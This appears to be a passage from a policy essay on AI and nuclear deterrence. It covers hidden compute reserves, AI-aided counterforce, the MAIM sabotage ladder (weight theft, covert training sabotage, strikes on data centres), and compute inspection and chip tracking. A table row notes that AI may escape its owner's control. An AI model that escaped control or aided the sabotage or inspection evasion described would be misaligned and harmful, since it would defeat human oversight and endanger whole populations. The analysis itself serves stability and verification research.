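Submarines are harder to find, and AI would have to make most of its contribution years before a crisis. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mainly listen for submarines, but modern ones are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, satellites that detect wakes, and instruments that measure how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Pruet and colleagues add that AI could help discover better superconductors for the magnetic instruments,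 though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. A navy would still have to build the sensors and place them at sea. Computers would then have to process the signals during a crisis, but a rival could try to blind the network by attacking the sensors instead of the computers.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects cheaper hardware to matter most. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. The leading country could then afford radar satellites over every ocean and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. His evidence includes the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and 21 to 22% on administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the remaining costs would still be 31 to 51% of the total,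 so rockets would become only two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching them by about 70 to 80%.

Pimpale thinks much of that remaining cost is also office work or overpriced parts. This is plausible for a star tracker, which can sell for more than $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars of components, but less so for metal and fuel. Whatever the saving, satellites already in orbit would stay there if someone bombed the data centre that helped design them.

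Most of the computing for a cyber operation also happens before the attack. Finding a flaw in a rival's software can take a lot of computing, but the malicious code then runs on the victim's own machines, and attacking the intruder's data centres wouldn't remove it. If the victim fixes the flaw, however, the intruder needs computing to find another. An operation also needs computing after it starts if AI agents choose their next steps as they go.

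Planning depends most on the computing available at the time, because a staff has to respond to what the enemy has just done. Pruet and colleagues describe planning systems by their depth, the number of successive decisions over which they can reliably judge the consequences. Some moves look attractive at first but turn out badly several steps later. A side that sees six steps ahead could lure a side that sees only four into such a move, so a small lead might suddenly matter a great deal.

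But planning may still work after heavy losses of computing. If each step offers ten serious options and a program checks all of them, every extra step multiplies the computing needed by ten. An attack that destroyed 90% of the computing would then reduce how far ahead the program could plan by only one step. Language models don't plan by checking every option, so this is only a rough guide.

| Advantage | Gained before the crisis | Computing needed during the crisis |
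|---|---|---|
| Finding mobile missiles | Satellites and trained image recognisers | Possibly a few racks, plus fresh images |
| Finding submarines | Sensors and underwater drones | Signal processing, amount unknown |
| Cheaper satellites and weapons | Nearly everything | Little |
| Cyber operations | Known flaws and hidden access | Little until the victim reacts |
| Planning | Trained models and prepared plans | The most, and more gives better plans |

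A government that bombs large data centres to save its missiles may therefore be bombing the wrong buildings. It may also overestimate how much computing a rival can use in the crisis, because the rival needs time to take over civilian accelerators. Pruet and colleagues call this delay "compute mobilisation latency" and suggest tracking it for each country.

### Whether AI makes a disarming strike possible

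Governments protect their nuclear missiles mainly by hardening and concealing them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that better accuracy is undermining hardening and better sensors are undermining concealment. Suppose a warhead must land within 100 metres of a silo to destroy it. If half of all warheads land within 200 metres of the aim point, each has a 16% chance of destroying the silo. If half land within 50 metres, the chance is 94%. However, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief based on the article, says mobile forces are still hard to find. Lieber and Press advise the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

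Critics of Lieber and Press agree that sensors are improving, but say that ways of hiding from them are improving too. In a letter the American Physical Society published in 2018, they object that Lieber and Press never compared hiders with seekers, and so had not shown that seekers would gain the advantage.

Thomas MacDonald has since made part of this comparison. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, he finds that crews can keep the trucks safe today with simple changes in how they operate them. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, concludes that cheap countermeasures also work against radar satellites. Lalwani's examples include covering roads with netting, building decoys, and moving at night or under cloud. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that AI may help hiders at least as much as finders.

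Nobody has tried to disarm a nuclear power, so the recent evidence is indirect. In June 2025 Israel said it had destroyed more than half of Iran's missile launchers in a twelve-day war. Its aircraft flew almost freely over Iran, yet Iran was still firing on the last day. Destroying half the launchers is a great success in a conventional war, but it would be a catastrophe for the attacker if the enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons from the rest. In the same month Ukraine damaged Russian long-range bombers with drones it had smuggled into Russia, but the bombers were parked in the open at known airfields.

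The attacker also has to deal with submarines, each of which can carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Missile defence can't yet make up for the weapons an attacker misses. Pimpale puts the American stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting. If the United States fired four at each of ten incoming missiles, there would still be about a one in three chance that at least one missile got through, even if the interceptors failed independently and the missiles carried no decoys.

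How much this matters depends on what a government would count as a successful first strike. Most academic specialists think a strike is useless if it leaves a rival with 10% of its arsenal, because the remaining weapons could still devastate the attacker. The United States has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government with that view would find AI useful even if it located only 90% of a rival's missiles, so the rival has reason to fear such AI long before it makes a perfect strike possible.

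### Why secrecy can restrain a rival or alarm it

An attack can't remove computing that the attacker hasn't located. If that computing can do the necessary work alone, the attacker starts a war without gaining anything from striking first. The owner also doesn't have to use its AI early for fear of losing it. This is the main argument for a hidden reserve, and a strong one, but it depends on the rival believing that the reserve exists and can do the work. The reserve also has to be able to communicate with the people who need it.

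The argument against hiding AI is that a rival may fear capabilities the owner doesn't have. Filling an ocean with sensors or building a national missile defence takes years and happens largely in plain view, so other countries have time to respond. Winter-Levy points out that better AI for processing intelligence a country already collects could go into use almost invisibly. A rival can't tell whether this has happened, and the owner can't easily show that it hasn't, because showing visitors one building doesn't prove there isn't another.

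Pruet and colleagues warn that such poor awareness can raise fears that invite a pre-emptive attack. They think the danger depends largely on whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or abruptly. If they arrive gradually, the side that is behind has time to adapt and loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, that side may prefer a war now to the future it expects. Secrecy makes it harder for that side to know which situation it faces.

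It may also misjudge how good the AI is. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how people often overrate a technology early on, then underrate it once it works well. An overrated AI system can provoke a rival, and is also dangerous if its owner trusts it too much.

### Capabilities that a government can't show

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* identifies private information as one reason governments fail to find it.

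Suppose two countries dispute a province, and a war would cost each of them 20% of the province's value. If each has an even chance of winning all of it, each expects 30% from a war (50 minus 20), so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30%. Now suppose one country secretly has AI that raises its chance of winning to 95%. It expects 75% from a war and won't settle for less. Its rival still thinks the odds are even and won't give up more than 70%. They fight, although the rival would have accepted far less than 30% if it had known the true odds.

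The stronger country could tell its rival about the AI, but a country without one would make the same claim. The stronger country could prove its claim by showing how the AI works, but then the rival might find a countermeasure. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls such capabilities clandestine, because they may stop working once an adversary knows about them. In the 1960s the United States secretly became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

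Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that governments are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if the adversary would be slow to respond. Their earlier article has examples of both choices:

- According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command. It gave the Soviets no hint of this, because they could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.
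- In 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. The United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio, partly to expose Soviet lies about the attack. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change of procedures.

A government can sometimes reveal what a weapon does and conceal how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had still seen no Soviet countermeasure. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure can lead competitors to waste money on defences against something they only half understand.

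Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, agrees that disclosure can help governments impress rivals and allies in peacetime, while concealment is more useful in a crisis. He also objects to extreme secrecy on practical grounds, because a weapon may fail when it is needed if its users have never practised with it. A secret AI system may have the same problem. Its owner can test it on old satellite images, but the officers who would act on its advice may never have heard of it.

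A state with AI that finds missile trucks has good reason to hide it, because netting and decoys are cheap and a rival could put them up quickly. While the AI stays hidden, the state can't use it to deter anyone or to get a better settlement. AI that is good at planning may be easier to reveal, because a rival can't work out how to stop an enemy just from knowing that it plans well.

A hidden reserve of ordinary servers has an advantage over both, because only its location has to be secret. A government could announce that it had bought 50,000 accelerators for the reserve, let sales records confirm the purchase, and keep the location secret. The announcement would prompt spies to look for the site, but the reserve can't discourage an attack without an announcement.

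### Illustration: a rival decides whether to strike

The numbers in this example are invented. A government is considering a strike on a rival's AI. It would lose 40 from war, whether or not the strike works. If it waits, it expects to lose 100 because of the AI, and a successful strike would prevent that loss.

Expected gain from striking = chance of success × loss averted − cost of war

Striking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 40% (40 ÷ 100). The government first puts its chances at 70%, but then begins to suspect that the rival has a hidden reserve.

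| What the government believes | Chance of success | Loss averted | Expected gain from striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no reserve | 70% | 100 | +30 |
| There may be a reserve | 35% | 100 | −5 |
| There may be a reserve, and the AI is twice as dangerous | 35% | 200 | +30 |

The suspected reserve restrains the government as long as the government's feared loss stays the same. If the suspicion also doubles that loss, striking is worthwhile above a 20% chance of success, and the expected gain is the same as before. A smaller increase can be enough, since at a 35% chance of success, any feared loss above about 114 makes the strike worthwhile.

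But this result assumes that a successful strike would avert the whole loss of 200. Suppose the chance of success fell to 35% because the government thinks there is an even chance that a reserve exists, in which case a strike on the known sites would achieve nothing. Suppose also that the additional danger comes only from the reserve. The strike can't avert that danger, so the expected gain stays at −5 however great the danger is. The extra fear is a reason to strike only if the strike can reach what the government fears, such as a known data centre with unknown models inside.

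A government that wants to prevent an attack would therefore do better to hide where its AI is located and be fairly open about how capable it is than to do the reverse. Full openness about capability is also risky, because it could confirm the rival's worst fears if the AI is very capable.

Governments in a crisis may not weigh their options this carefully. A rival that can't attack the AI itself may instead attack the forces it guides, such as bombers or missile bases, or launch its own nuclear missiles before the AI can find them.

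The example also treats the loss from waiting as certain. If the government put the chance of that loss at 50%, the expected loss would be 50, and striking would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 80%. The government would then hold back even if there were no reserve. If the expected loss were below 40, striking would be worse than waiting even if it were certain to succeed. A state could therefore do as much to prevent a strike by reassuring its rival about how it will use its AI as by hiding the servers.

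### Where the comparison with submarines holds and fails

A declared reserve at a secret address resembles a force of missile submarines, because a rival knows that an attack would leave something behind.

But a single surviving submarine can be enough to deter an attack, because it can destroy cities. Surviving servers can't retaliate and can only keep some work going, so their value depends on how much work that is. Submarine crews can also act when cut off. For example, British boats carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed. A disconnected AI reserve has no new information to work on and nobody to advise.

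Searching for hidden data centres is also very different from searching for submarines, because data centres don't move. A submarine that a navy has found may be lost again a day later, so an attacker has to know where all of them are at the same moment. An intelligence service can find data centres one at a time over several years and keep their locations on file until a war. The owner may never learn that its reserve is no longer secret.

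The comparison with submarines is weakest when the AI's job is to find a rival's nuclear forces. Submarines calm a crisis mainly because they let a country retaliate after an attack, so it needn't rush. AI that tracks a rival's missile trucks helps a country attack first, and hiding that AI leaves the rival with a threat it can't remove. A hidden reserve that runs air defence or manages supplies for a country's own forces is much closer to the submarine, since the rival loses little if the reserve survives. But the same servers can do either job, and the rival can't see which one they're doing.

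### Attacks that look like attacks on nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications are the sensors, command posts and networks that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. The American system has more than 150 parts. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that AI is becoming more integrated with these systems. The United States said in 2022 that a human would stay involved in all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control that decision. These commitments still allow AI to sort the warning data a president sees.

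No public evidence shows that any country runs part of its nuclear command in a commercial AI data centre. But the Pentagon hasn't said where its classified AI runs, so a rival can't rule out that a given building supports nuclear command. Strategists call the mixing of nuclear and other military functions entanglement.

Suppose a data centre sorts drone footage for an army and also helps to combine readings from missile-warning sensors. An enemy that knows only about the drone footage destroys the centre with conventional missiles. The defender loses some of its ability to detect missiles and can't tell whether the enemy meant to blind it before a nuclear attack. It sends its missile trucks out of their garrisons as a precaution. The enemy sees them leave and wonders whether the defender is about to fire.

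This can happen even if the site has no nuclear role. In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, Balents (2026) gives the example of Northern Virginia, where more than 300 data centres stand a short drive from the Pentagon and the CIA. A missile attack on one of them could, in its first minutes, look like an attack on the American leadership. The 2018 American nuclear policy review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons.

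Cyber operations carry the same danger at an earlier stage. Winter-Levy notes that an intruder in a nuclear command network would probably need lasting access, which the victim may discover. Because the same access allows both spying and disabling the network, the victim then has to decide which the intruder intended.

A government could keep nuclear work out of its shared data centres and say so. This would remove the worst consequence of a strike on them, and it is easy to do if the nuclear work needs only a few racks. Even a rival that doubted the statement would have less reason to assume the worst. If the government instead refuses to say what any of its sites do, an enemy will find it harder to pick out the important ones, but a cautious enemy will also find it harder to avoid those where a strike could start a nuclear war.

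### Pressure to use an advantage early

A country can lose an AI advantage if an enemy destroys its computers, finds a countermeasure, or builds AI that is just as good. Hiding the computers helps only against destruction. A country with a perfectly hidden data centre may still expect its rival to catch up within six months, and a dispute it can win now to be harder to win next year.

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI gives one country an advantage with how fast the others adapt. If the advantage comes faster, the others are vulnerable for a time. The American lead in tracking Soviet submarines created a similar period between the 1960s and the 1980s. The lead was never good enough for a disarming strike, and Soviet boats later became quieter and patrolled closer to home, where Soviet aircraft and ships could protect them. The United States had a larger advantage from 1945 to 1949, when it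 alone had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union then either.

These cases suggest that leaders are reluctant to start a major war just to use an advantage they may soon lose. With AI, they would also have reason to doubt that an attack would work. Nobody can rehearse an attack on every missile and submarine of a nuclear power, and an intruder can test malicious code only on a copy of the target network, which may differ from the real one. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons are.

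The pressure to strike first is probably greater for smaller operations. A general with secret code that can switch off an enemy's air defence radars knows the code may stop working after the next software update. If the general expects war within days, waiting may mean losing the code before it is used, but using it could start the war. AI that finds software flaws quickly could add to this pressure if defenders use it to fix them just as quickly, because attackers would have less time to use each flaw.

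The other country faces similar pressure over its nuclear weapons. If it thinks a rival's AI may soon find them, it can build more missiles and decoys, which is expensive but fairly safe. It can also let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or prepare to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. These last two steps make retaliation more certain, but they also make a launch by mistake more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Pimpale writes that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would leave an officer very little time to judge whether a warning was false.

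A country may take these steps merely because it believes that AI will one day find its missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that governments confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems. If so, countries with small or exposed arsenals are the most likely to take such risks, and a rival's secret AI gives them another reason to doubt that their weapons would survive an attack.

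## Deterrence by sabotage, and inspection, when computing is hidden

Short of war, a government that fears a rival's AI project can threaten to sabotage it, or it can negotiate limits and send inspectors to check that the rival keeps to them. Either way, it needs to know a lot about the rival's computing, and the rival may have hidden some of it.

### The threat and its steps

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the first option Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other in retaliation for an attack. Hendrycks is the director of the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI at the time.

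*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that one country's attempt to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not the country keeps control of the AI. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that nobody else can counter. Rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, and a government that expects this has little reason to start.

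*Superintelligence Strategy* treats an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI, as the most worrying development. It gives the hypothetical example of an AI that works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher and is copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of it would fit into a year.

They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder:

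1. Espionage against developers, their staff and their buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, which includes stealing weights and secretly making training go worse.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres or threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and that great powers are already in this situation without having signed an agreement. But the situation could break down, and they recommend several ways to maintain it. They say each side should make clear how it would respond to particular actions, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, build large data centres far from cities,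 open them to some form of inspection, and agree not to fortify them. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences so that both remained vulnerable to retaliation.

### What a rival would have to see

The threat of sabotage works only if the rival learns that a project exists, that it is close to a dangerous threshold, and that an attack can reach its computers.

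Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. This is true of a gigawatt campus, but detection becomes unreliable somewhere near 10 megawatts, even when the owner isn't trying to hide. The claim therefore holds for a project at today's record scale on a single site, but much less well for one that is smaller or spread across several sites.

Satellites are little help in telling whether the threshold has been crossed. An automated research team consists mostly of copies of a finished model running on servers, plus chips for experiments. At one copy per server, 10,000 copies would fit in the ministry's large fleet. From outside, that fleet would look much like one that answers customers' questions. Only a spy, an inspector or someone on the staff could tell the two apart.

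Even a rival that knows all this may be unable to stop the work for long if the owner has spare servers, disconnected networks or a supply of new chips.

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on one weak step. A government expects to gain 100 if its AI project succeeds and lose 60 if a rival sabotages it. The rival has a chance *p* of stopping the project.

Expected gain = 100 × (1 − *p*) − 60 × *p*

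The project is not worth starting if *p* is above 62.5%. If the rival has a 90% chance of success at each of the three steps, *p* is 73% and the threat deters the owner. If the owner hides the project well enough to cut the rival's chance at the first step to 50%, *p* falls to 41% and the expected gain is +35. The owner can therefore defeat the threat by making one step unreliable for the rival, without hiding everything.

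The rival can make up for poor information by threatening greater losses. If sabotage would bring losses of 300 instead of 60, any *p* above 25% would deter the government. This is why the threats at the top of the ladder, against things unrelated to AI, matter even if nobody expects escalation to go that far. But such large threats are also harder to believe.

### Mistaking a rival's progress

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes two mistakes a government could make. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China was surging ahead, and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, letting China reach superintelligence unopposed.

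False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a country has 50 large AI sites, one of which houses a dangerous project. A rival's analysts recognise such a project 90% of the time, but also wrongly suspect 5% of harmless sites. On average, they would raise 2.45 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so only about 27% of their alarms would be real.

AI Frontiers gives four reasons to expect such mistakes, and hidden buildings are only part of the trouble.

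**Governments may watch the wrong things.** They count chips and data centres, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer in their paper, which cites a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used to train models and their scores on standard tests. But their chart covers models whose training computing differed about a thousandfold, so a developer could get three times as much from each chip as its rivals without noticeably weakening the correlation. Governments could miss such an advantage even if every data centre were open to view, because it lies in the software.

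**Progress may be too fast.** A breakthrough could be over before spies reported it, and each side might attack early for fear that the other was about to. MAIM's defenders reply that an intelligence recursion would probably take months and that outsiders could notice it. Nobody has seen one, so critics and defenders are both guessing. Concealment would make the problem worse by delaying the first warning, but the problem would exist without it.

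**Development may be scattered.** AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American developers of leading models, some with several sites. This objection depends heavily on sites being hidden, because a rival could watch a dozen known campuses but not hundreds of ordinary-looking buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help in the far future, when development may need less centralised computing. AI Frontiers objects that such inspectors don't exist yet and might arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

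**Spying can itself provoke a crisis.** An agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually copy its work too, and the rival can't tell which the agent intends. Governments may also spread false information to make their progress look slower. Openness to inspection would reduce the danger of a crisis by giving rivals less reason to send spies.

The United States and China would also differ in how well they could see each other's projects. According to AI Frontiers, American companies' security is lax, while Chinese developers have close ties to a state that watches its citizens closely. However, Chinese companies publish many of their models. Deterrence isn't mutual if China can see American projects but the United States can't see Chinese ones.

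### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney, who work with the think tank IAPS, compare MAIM with seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They build partly on a RAND analysis by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. The last column of the table shows which of Wildeford and Delaney's doubts depend on hidden computing.

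| Nuclear deterrence | AI projects | Does the doubt depend on hidden computing? |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack | No |
| The victim sees the attack coming | Work may be underground or scattered, and outsiders can't easily judge what an AI can do | Partly |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attacks that use AI may be impossible to trace | No |
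| The means to retaliate survive | Nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable | No |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Cyberattacks may fail, and the owner can rebuild, move or fortify | Largely |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | AI may escape its owner's control | No |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think in these terms | No |

Two unsigned comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article defend MAIM. One, apparently by an author of the original paper, proposes thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a red line. This is clearer than "too much progress", but it describes an activity inside a building, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to see.

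The other comment objects that the points about tracing attacks and surviving them misread the proposal, because MAIM is about attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AI, and it is obvious who launched a missile. This is right about missiles, but most steps on MAIM's escalation ladder fall short of missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some cyberattacks partly because they leave few signs and training runs often go wrong anyway. A developer that blames bad luck for a failed run has no reason to stop, so covert sabotage can delay a project without deterring anyone.

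Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. The second comment replies that what matters is the gap in ability, and that a six-month lead could make that gap very large if AI began to speed up its own development. It counts the theft of weights as a form of sabotage because theft narrows the gap.

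The doubt about credibility is harder to answer. The United States has said that it might respond to some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who considered bombing an American data centre would have to weigh the danger of nuclear war now against the danger of American domination later. They might well prefer to wait. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. This record counts against MAIM between nuclear powers, even if both can see every data centre.

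A leading country could also refuse to play its part. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifying AI projects and making their progress hard for outsiders to judge. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. The second comment concedes that such a strategy is plausible, though destabilising, and that poor visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. But it argues that this isn't yet a problem, because security is terrible and there are few leading data centres. If so, MAIM works best while no country takes it seriously enough to hide its AI projects.

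### Staying above ground and away from cities

A threat to sabotage visible projects gives their owners a reason to bury them. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying the largest projects would fail. They expect underground construction to take three to five times as long as usual, or 4.5 to 12.5 years instead of 18 to 30 months, and to cost several hundred billion dollars in total. During that time, rivals could sabotage the work or threaten something else the owner values. One of the comments adds that a state could demand an end to the digging as soon as it began.

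That would require rivals to agree on why a state is building underground. The United Arab Emirates is considering data halls inside mountains because Iran has attacked data centres in the Gulf, not because it is racing to superintelligence. Under a ban on fortified data centres, the same tunnel could be a sensible precaution or a hostile act. A limit on power supply might distinguish the two, since 1 megawatt could keep a headquarters' AI running in a bunker but would be far too little to train a leading model.

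Putting data centres far from cities would reduce civilian deaths in an attack. This is easier for training than for inference. But much of the present computing is already in or near cities, such as Colossus 2 in Memphis and the many sites in Northern Virginia. Even the Army's new sites are not all remote. Dugway is in the Utah desert, but Fort Bliss borders El Paso.

Remote sites also make it easier to decide to attack. A president might be more willing to bomb a data centre alone in a desert than one next to a hospital. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because they want the threat to be believable and the damage limited, but it's a serious drawback for an army that needs its AI to survive a war.

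### Checking the computing that a country declares

Inspections could reduce the need for threats, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear of sabotage gives a country a reason to let inspectors in. They dismiss a treaty without verification as toothless.

Baker and colleagues start from a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency and divide the work into four checks:

- Did the declared computing jobs happen as described?
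- Did those jobs follow the rules?
- Did the known data centres run any other large jobs?
- Are there large groups of AI chips that nobody declared?

A cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation of each of the first three kinds but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, their chance of catching a cheat under the agreement as a whole is about 30%.

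Inspectors could check the declared jobs by repeating random pieces of a training run on machines they trust and comparing the results. If 1% of the pieces were false, a sample of 100 would include at least one false piece 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 would include one 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues warn that a clever cheat might fake results that pass this test, so inspectors would need other checks as well.

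Inspectors could look for undeclared jobs by adding up the computing time. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If power meters show that the chips were busy throughout, but the declared jobs account for only 6.5 million, the owner has to explain the other 700,000. But meters are imprecise. With a 5% error, about 360,000 chip-hours could go unnoticed, equivalent to 500 chips working all month. In a country with a million chips, the same error could hide the use of 50,000 chips. Baker and colleagues accept that such methods suit agreements in which a small undeclared share does little harm.

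Inspections must also protect the owner's secrets, such as its model weights, without letting the owner rig the machines. One answer is a small computing centre guarded by both sides. The inspectors supply and secure the computers inside, while the owner controls the outer room and everything that leaves it. The computers process the owner's data and output only a short verdict.

Inspectors could learn more about what the AI chips do from security features inside them, but may not be able to trust those features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had passed a demanding certification. Baker and colleagues calculate that if existing chips proved unsuitable, replacing them would cost $120 billion (4 million H100s at $30,000 each). Separate monitoring devices could be added to existing chips, but engineers have yet to develop and test many of them.

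### Where a hidden site defeats the check

None of these methods works at a building the inspectors don't know about, and they need a reason to suspect a site before they can visit it. Baker and colleagues expect inspections to struggle against well-hidden data centres and training spread over many small ones. They rely more on keeping track of chips and on people who might reveal hidden activity.

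A frontier AI project still involves many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models, without counting many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Automation could reduce these numbers, and a site that only runs a finished model for an army already needs far fewer people.

Such a site might not break the agreement. Baker and colleagues aim their checks at projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, because policing smaller ones would intrude on ordinary businesses. The ministry's ten servers contain only 80 chips, but its fleet of 10,000 servers contains 80,000 and would have to be declared. The agreement could therefore limit the largest military uses of AI without covering a command staff's bunker, even though the bunker's computers might be enough to search for missile trucks.

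Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones. Each country would keep a register of its chips, and inspectors would visit the declared data centres, check that a random sample of the chips was there, and leave cameras to check that none were moved. This could begin without new technology, but it would need far more access than governments now allow.

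Chips made before tracking began are the weak point. Millions are already in use without a central record, and a site stocked with them could stay outside the system. If the world's stock continued to grow 2.6 times a year and the site got no new chips, its share would fall to about a seventh of its starting level in two years. But if training keeps becoming three times as efficient each year, the same chips could do nine times as much useful training by then. The hidden project would become more capable even as it fell behind its rivals. Over time, it would therefore get easier to enforce an agreement to prevent a secret lead, but harder to enforce a ban on reaching some fixed level of ability.

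### When the inspectors' list is also a target list

The owner of a military data centre has a more basic objection to declaring it. Even an honest declaration gives a rival the address.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that an agreement needs enough openness to show that both sides are complying, but that too much openness makes a country easier to attack. If no level of openness can show compliance without creating that danger, the countries build weapons even though both would prefer a limit. Iraq had reason to worry in the 1990s that inspections would expose it to attack. American and British forces bombed it for four days in December 1998, and newspapers soon reported that American intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services.

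Declaring its data centres can make a country much more vulnerable to attack. In the earlier example, the attacker had located only 46% of the country's computing and destroyed 90% of that, so 59% of the total survived. If the country had declared every site, the same attacker would have left only 10%.

Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the same risk, and that deterrence and physical protection could reduce it. The comparison is encouraging, but it understates the risk of declaring data centres. Satellites had already found the missile silos, the submarines on patrol stayed hidden, and an attack on either country's bases would have risked nuclear retaliation. A government that declared a secret data centre might tell its rival something new, and it couldn't be certain that an attack would bring a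 comparable response.

The target list is useful for MAIM, because each side is supposed to know that the other can hit its most dangerous projects. But an army doesn't want its enemy to be able to hit the computers it must use during a war. These aims conflict less if the two kinds of work are done on separate computers. A leading training cluster is too large to hide easily, so declaring it reveals little. A few racks for wartime planning are easy to hide and matter little to a race for superintelligence. A large fleet between these two sizes is the difficult case, because it could run either an army's everyday AI or thousands of automated researchers, and inspectors would want to know which.

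### Counting chips without giving addresses

A country could reassure its rival about how much computing it has without revealing where all of it is. Suppose the rival will accept a limit only if it can account for 90% of the country's chips, but the country won't let the rival locate more than 70%. They can't reach an agreement that depends on knowing the chips' locations, but they might reach one based on verified totals if the country can prove that it holds another 20% without showing where.

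In the simplest version, a state declares how much computing it has but keeps the location secret. The declared total is only as reliable as the factory and sales records behind it, and a chip counted at the factory may since have been resold.

Chips could also report roughly where they are. A server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip replies, using a secret key to prove its identity. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond of the signal being sent is at most 100 km away. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, enough to confirm the country but not to identify the building. The method fails if the owner extracts the key and lets another machine answer. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that chips secure enough to resist a powerful state would take at least two years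 to develop, though putting a separate security processor beside each existing chip might shorten this to one to two years. Mass production would take longer.

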